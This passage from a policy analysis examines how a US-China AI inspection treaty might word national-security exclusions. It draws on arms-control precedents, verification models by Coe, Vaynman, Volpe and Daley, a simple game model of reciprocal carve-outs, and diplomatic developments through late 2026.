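The rules on training are stricter. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to check the code and give written approval for any run larger than 16 H100s could complete in about a week. International staff would also have access to the training data, under supervision that the notes say would protect classified data, among other material. A Chinese inspector might therefore examine the code for a Pentagon model. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, but doesn't name military work among them.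 Neither government seems likely to accept this without changes, and the notes concede that even different levels of inspection could seem unfair.

Once a challenge inspection was approved, inspectors would get access to the site within 24 hours, and each country could receive up to 20 such inspections a year. But approval would need a consensus of the executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so the suspected state could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Another version of the draft, *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, requires only a majority of the council, but with two members, both would still have to agree.

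Other proposals include ways to check excluded work without revealing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be running an undeclared job, but the auditor learns nothing about the job. Inspectors could use this method to check that the chips around an excluded cluster were not being secretly used for its work.

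Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips can still be used to answer users' questions, but they cannot efficiently join a large training run. Work on a military cluster built this way could stay secret without the cluster being much use for a forbidden training run. Without such limits, exempting small clusters would be risky, because several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each might be used together to train a model.

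### Which wordings would narrow a claim based on fusion

The table sets out the four parts of the exclusion in each text.

| Text | Qualifying test | Unit of exclusion | Who decides | What the state may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear offer | Direct national security significance | Facility | United States | The whole facility |
| Chinese nuclear offer | None; China lists what is open | Facility | China | The whole facility |
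| US Additional Protocol | Direct national security significance | Activity, location or information | United States | Access and any declaration |
| India's separation plan | Harm to national security, or location in a strategic hub | Facility | India | The whole facility |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons | Document, machine or room | Host, then the council | Sight of the item |
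| EU AI Act | Exclusively military, defence or security purpose | AI system | EU regulators and courts | Everything the Act requires |
| Council of Europe convention | Related to defence or national security | Activity | Mostly each member | Everything the convention requires |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Sensitive for national security | Cluster | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | Some physical access |

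Exempting activities instead of firms would do the most to narrow claims to exemption based on military-civil fusion. Most of the military ties that fusion creates belong to companies, so they would not matter if the treaty exempted only exclusively military computing. But inspectors would still have to confirm at least how much computing an exempt cluster uses.

A closed list of sites would settle many arguments in advance, but its effect depends on whether it names the open sites or the excluded ones. The American and Chinese nuclear agreements list the open facilities, so anything missing from the list is closed. An AI agreement could instead list the excluded clusters and the number of chips in each. Inspectors could then demand access to any site not on the list, including a data centre newly discovered by satellite. Neither side should be able to add a cluster without the other's consent,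 or at least long notice, because a list that one government can change at will is self-judging in practice.

Such a list would show a rival where some military computers are. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk in the 1991 START I treaty, when they exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons in a classified annex, according to the notes to the draft superintelligence treaty.

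*Physical separation* would make the other wordings easier to check. START I also barred both sides from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites, so that nobody could confuse military sites with civilian ones. Under the earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. They could weigh the larger vehicles leaving the factory and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory.

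Monitoring from outside would reveal less about a data centre, because a trained model can be sent out over a network. Electricity use, heat and network traffic would give some clues, but inspectors would probably need more, according to the draft's notes. Separation could also hinder inspectors if a treaty copied India's rule on strategic hubs. The PLA could put a small computing centre on a commercial campus and claim that the whole campus was sensitive. To prevent this, the treaty would need a clause stating that a civilian cluster does not become exempt because it is near a military facility.

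*A duty to give reasons* is probably the weakest of these when used alone. Beijing could cite Chapter 56 of its Five-Year Plan as the reason for closing any large data centre to inspectors, and a reviewer as lenient as the 2019 trade panel might accept it. The duty would be more useful if the treaty required a particular contract or military order as the reason, and ruled out general policy and laws that apply to every company. It would also help if the treaty required another way of answering the inspectors' question, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

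A treaty could exempt only listed, physically separate clusters of up to 1,000 chips each that did exclusively military work. The chatbot company could then close only its 200 translation chips to inspectors. To close all three data centres, Beijing would have to divide them into dozens of small military clusters, get each one listed, and stop the company from running its chatbot on any of them.

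## How the two governments would weigh exclusions on both sides

Careful wording can keep a carve-out small, but only if both governments want a small one. Each would like to see as much as possible of the other's computing and show as little as possible of its own. A reciprocal exclusion makes them choose between these goals, because any wording that exempts American military work from Chinese inspection also exempts Chinese military work from American inspection.

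### Detecting cheating without giving away secrets

The same problem runs through the history of arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though both would save money by doing so. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully account for this, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in.

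They argue that states refuse because inspections reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns things that would help an enemy attack the base. An agreement therefore has to give inspectors a good chance of detecting cheating without giving their government much of a military advantage, and for some weapons no level of inspection does both.

Their model has one state that might arm and a rival that watches it. If the first state admits no inspectors, the rival has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. An agreement on those terms can hold only if

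δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, such as a month. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, drawn from what both sides save by avoiding an arms race. The cheat loses that reward if the effort succeeds, because finished weapons are visible in the model. It also loses the reward if the effort fails but the rival notices it, which happens with probability τ.

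Suppose an effort to arm has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in a month, and the rival's spies have a 20 percent chance of noticing one that fails. The cheating state then loses the reward 28 percent of the time. If inspectors raised the chance of detection to 90 percent, it would lose the reward 91 percent of the time. But admitting inspectors also improves the rival's prospects in a war or an arms race. If it improves them too much, the rival does better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. Only one state can arm in this version of the model, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold if both can.

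They test the theory on three sets of arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own, and accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they expected them to reveal little.

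Iraq is the most instructive case for a carve-out. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction sustained suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. If China closed a data centre to inspectors, Washington would have similar trouble telling whether China was hiding a violation or feared how the United States would use what inspectors learned.

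When governments agree to a carve-out, they give up detecting violations in one part of a country to make inspection of the rest acceptable. This works best if the excluded part holds most of the military secrets but little of the computing needed to violate the agreement. Such a part is harder to find when military work is spread more widely across commercial data centres.

### Why AI looks hard to control

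In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked which technologies make the trade-off severe. The first of their two variables, *distinguishability*, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how similar its military and civilian development are, how states deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely.

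*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes close inspection more dangerous for the inspected country, because an inspector may learn about other systems that use the same technology or are in the same building. Even a visit to a civilian factory can reveal how much the country could produce in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some of these changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

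| Military and civilian uses | Breadth of use | Episodes | Result | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Agreements | Long-range missiles after 1970; early satellites |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Some agreements, with close inspection or narrow bans | Nuclear material; chemical weapons |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Many agreements, with few or restricted inspections | Warships; aircraft |
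| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Almost no agreements | Drones; cyber weapons; later satellites |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". Its one exception is the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

A technology can move between these groups. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, both countries kept their missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The United States therefore stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

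As satellites took on more military and commercial jobs, by contrast, it became harder to tell a repair craft from a weapon, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in any ban. The United States said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any signs of military use would probably be buried in a system's code, and so many military and commercial products will depend on AI that inspecting one could expose weaknesses in others.

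Military-civil fusion makes inspections less able to identify military use and more likely to reveal military information. If a company uses the same chips to serve civilian and military customers, an inspector can't tell the two uses apart from outside. Rules requiring civilian infrastructure to meet defence standards also make it faster to convert a data centre to military use. The more the PLA relies on commercial computing, the more an inspector can learn about it by visiting a commercial site. The Pentagon's contracts with nearly every leading American developer have similar effects.

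Chinese secrecy law hinders fusion here because it requires separate systems for classified work. Fusion may also be progressing as slowly as its Chinese critics say. If so, it has changed both variables less than Party documents suggest.

The forecast for AI is also an extrapolation. The 24 technologies exclude components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. AI chips arguably belong in both groups. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of what they left out would fall in the dead zone and that no agreements limit it, but they add that states had little reason to limit it anyway. The study is therefore stronger evidence about drones than about computing. Nuclear material is perhaps a closer comparison, since it is an ingredient that inspectors can count. But states accepted close inspection of nuclear material because few other things depend on it, whereas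 many things plainly depend on AI chips.

### Whether large clusters are easier to watch

One reply to this pessimism is that inspectors don't need to read code. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, points out that training a model on thousands of chips takes an industrial installation with a great deal of power, cooling and networking. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it.

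A rule of this kind avoids much of the problem of telling military AI work from civilian work, because inspectors would have to measure a training run, which is easier than deciding whether it is military. A carve-out for military work would make inspection safer, but it would also bring the problem back. Somebody would have to decide which runs count as military, and military-civil fusion blurs that distinction.

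The reply addresses integration less well, because one cluster may serve researchers, customers and intelligence analysts. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, an inspector might need to know how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. According to Daley, the inspector could then work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are.

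Technology that makes monitoring less intrusive may help less than it seems to. The AI that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to infer other things from the same data. Suppose the invented chatbot company reports only its total daily chip-hours. An analyst who combined those totals with electricity records, job advertisements and satellite images might learn when the company starts training a new model, or when the PLA borrows some of its chips. China would also have to consider what future AI systems could extract from data inspectors had already stored.

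Daley argues that this creates a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what it shows. The other government is then less certain that the first isn't cheating, and opponents of the agreement there use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

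The standard of proof is partly political. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The negotiations failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

A carve-out would be the bluntest way for a government to limit what it shows. Each time the rival's analysis improved, the government would have another reason to widen the carve-out, and each widening would make the rival more suspicious.

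Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what information leaves the building. He cites early work that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but calls it conjecture that this could work against a hostile state. He also wants experts from both countries to test monitoring systems before negotiators settle their positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, though it took them two decades.

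The loop is plausible but not inevitable. Superpowers accepted inspections when they expected to reveal little, so a reliable filter could stop the loop early. Nobody knows yet whether AI will improve filters faster than it improves spying.

### A model with two carve-outs

A small invented model shows how exclusions on both sides interact. Two countries, A and B, are considering an inspection agreement, and zero represents having no agreement. A's gain from signing is

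A's gain = b(1 − eB) − c(1 − eA) − h·eB

Here eA and eB are the shares of computing that each country excludes. The value to A of seeing all of B's computing is b, the loss to A from showing all of its own is c, and the harm from breaches B could hide if it hid everything is h. Hidden breaches do more damage under an agreement than without one, because A has held back its own work, believing B is doing the same. B's gain follows the same formula with A and B swapped.

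Suppose, purely for illustration, that b is 10, c is 4 and h is 6. If both countries exclude the same share, e, each gains 6 − 12e, which is positive only if e is below one half. If A excludes a share eA and B excludes eB, A gains 6 + 4eA − 16eB, so an exclusion by B reduces A's gain four times as much as an equally large exclusion by A raises it.

| Situation | A excludes | B excludes | A's gain | B's gain |
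|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both exclusions are narrow | 10% | 10% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B's exclusion is much wider | 20% | 60% | −2.8 | 5.2 |
| A widens its own to match | 60% | 60% | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| No agreement | — | — | 0 | 0 |

B would prefer the second row, but A would refuse to sign. Unless B can compensate A, B's realistic options are a narrow exclusion or no agreement. The two gains in the second row add up to 2.4, so B could give A something worth 3, such as a trade concession, and both would come out slightly ahead.

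After signing, each country has a reason to widen its own exclusion. Starting from the first row, if B widened its exclusion to 60 percent while A stayed at 10 percent, B's gain would rise to 6.8 and A's would fall to −3.2. A self-judging clause would let B do this without breaking the agreement. A would probably widen its exclusion in response, and both would end up worse off than if they had never signed.

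The two countries may also value secrecy differently. If c were 12 for a country that feared spying more than it valued seeing its rival's computing, equal exclusions of any size would leave it worse off. It would sign only if its own exclusion were larger than its rival's, for example more than 30 percent if its rival excluded 10 percent.

The model oversimplifies by treating harm as growing steadily with the excluded share, when a forbidden training run needs a certain number of chips in one place or linked together. It also assumes that each country knows the other's share, but a country would not know this if the other could exclude data centres without declaring them.

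### How identical wording produces unequal shares

Either country could be B in the table. On the public evidence, exempting every company with a military contract would give the United States the wider exclusion, while exempting companies in fusion zones or affiliated with MIIT would benefit only China.

The effect of an exclusion also depends on how companies organise their work. If American developers ran military jobs on separate government systems while Chinese developers ran them on commercial clusters, a clause exempting "any cluster used for military work" would hide much more activity in China than in the United States. The reverse is equally possible, and governments could rearrange the work once they saw the wording.

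Equal limits can also favor one country. Suppose the United States had ten million AI chips and China had two million. A limit of 5 percent would let the United States exclude 500,000 chips and China only 100,000. A limit of 100,000 chips each would cover 1 percent of American computing and 5 percent of Chinese computing. China would probably prefer the fixed number. A fixed number is also better for detecting forbidden runs, because the size of a run depends on how many chips it uses, not on how many the country has.

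American exclusions would also be easier to check than Chinese ones. Chinese officials could compare an American claim with court records and Pentagon announcements, while American officials would have to rely more on documents Beijing chose to provide.

### Beijing's reasons

China has no published position on national security carve-outs in an AI inspection agreement, so its likely view must be inferred from what it says about related matters. Its officials have treated one form of monitoring as a security threat. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location. Several proposals for verifying AI agreements also rely on chips that report information about themselves.

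American commentary may strengthen the suspicion. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They were addressing an American audience, but a Chinese security official could cite the same argument against inspections.

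Being behind in chips gives China further reasons for caution. Inspectors who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre might find American ones imported in breach of export controls. They would also learn how well Chinese chips perform and how many China can make, which would help Washington decide what to restrict next. China has taken a similar position on nuclear weapons, saying it is unreasonable to expect China to join disarmament talks with two countries that have far larger arsenals.

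However, Beijing may not see itself as far behind in AI overall. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected further American restrictions to make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. If Chinese leaders share these views, they may prefer to postpone any limits until they can negotiate from a stronger position.

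China's complaints that Washington stretches national security too far suggest that it would favour narrow wording. If Beijing believes this, it should worry about what the United States would hide behind a vague reciprocal clause. But fusion policy also gives Beijing more use for a vague clause, and it might value its own secrecy more than a view of American data centres. In the model, that preference would give China a high c.

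### Washington's reasons

The United States also has no published position on such a carve-out, but its officials suspect China of hiding military programmes in other fields. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests and muffling them to avoid detection. China denied the accusation. Officials who believe it are unlikely to accept an exclusion whose size they can't check.

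Protecting the American lead is the more prominent concern in recent statements. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led AI talks with China, called the United States an "AI superpower" and said China was "trailing substantially" (IANS, *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). In November, after the leaders met in Shenzhen, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips.

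That week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. These controls slow China's AI development without requiring the United States to show China anything. An inspection agreement would have to offer Washington something export controls can't, such as warning of a dangerous Chinese project.

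Warning is worth less to a country that expects to stay ahead. Daley argues that both countries have an interest in warning only if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent. If American leaders expected their lead to become decisive, they would have little reason to let China monitor it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that President Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership.

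The Pentagon might want a wide exclusion for its AI suppliers, because they are also the companies with the most to inspect, while the State Department argued for a narrow one in China. The companies could side with the Pentagon, since an exclusion would also keep Chinese inspectors away from their commercial secrets.

### The choices open to each side

Accepting wide exclusions would be the easiest way to get a signed agreement. It might be reasonable if the agreement only covered warnings or shared testing methods, because a large hidden area would then do little extra harm. It would be a poor choice for an agreement that limited training runs, because the country that complied would hold back while its rival could lawfully hide a run of any size.

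*Insisting on narrow exclusions* gives both countries a good result in the model, but each would have to disclose some things it would rather not. The United States would have to tell China how many chips its classified clusters contain, and China would have to tell the United States the same about the PLA's clusters. Neither country has done anything like this for AI.

*Matching the rival's exclusions* works better as a threat than as a policy. In the model, A reduces its loss from 2.8 to 1.2 by matching B's wide exclusion, while B's gain of 5.2 becomes a loss. B therefore has a good reason to keep its exclusion narrow if it expects A to match it. If A carries out the threat, both countries are worse off than without an agreement, and the change might be hard to undo because the newly exempt companies would lobby to stay exempt.

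*Relying on intelligence* would spare both countries the harm of showing their computing to inspectors. Each would instead observe some share of the other's computing through satellites, spies and trade records. With the model's numbers, an agreement is worthwhile if that share is more than 37.5 percent. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked this way, since battleships were hard to hide. Satellites can find large data centres but can't see what the chips are computing, so intelligence could support a limit on the number or size of data centres much better than a limit on what companies train in them.

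*Refusing* carries no penalty in the model because it is the baseline for the other options. In reality, both countries would continue an expensive race, each with little warning of what the other was doing. A government might still prefer this if it expected to win or thought the other would cheat. Refusal also requires no agreement between the Pentagon and the State Department, or between the PLA and the Chinese foreign ministry, which makes it the most likely outcome if nobody pushes for anything else.

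Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could avoid the problem by regulating how they use AI instead of how much of it they have. For example, a rule against letting AI launch an attack doesn't require counting chips, so it needs no carve-out. But a violation may become visible only after the attack.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The two governments have so far agreed on rules of this milder kind, without inspections, but their support for such rules has been uneven. In February 2026, both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at an international summit in A Coruña, Spain, although dozens of other countries signed it. The United States had endorsed a similar text in Seoul in 2024, but China had not.

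Trump and Xi then met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The summit produced few major new deals, according to Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). But the leaders did agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The White House said afterwards that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity" (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). Reciprocity would be a natural principle for a carve-out too, though it doesn't settle whether the wording should be the same for both sides or the carve-out should exempt an equal share of each side's AI activity.

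China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration. Trade officials are used to bargaining over access and tariffs, but both countries' armed forces and intelligence services would have to agree to a carve-out.

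Xi visited Washington later that month. The two countries agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he warned against "illusions" about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, a week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Each government would presumably decide which of its own incidents to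 report, so the channel needs no carve-out.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself. This is a rule about use, which Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone. Compliance would be difficult to check because an observer who sees a missile launch can't see whether a human or an AI ordered it.

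It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue separately from the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
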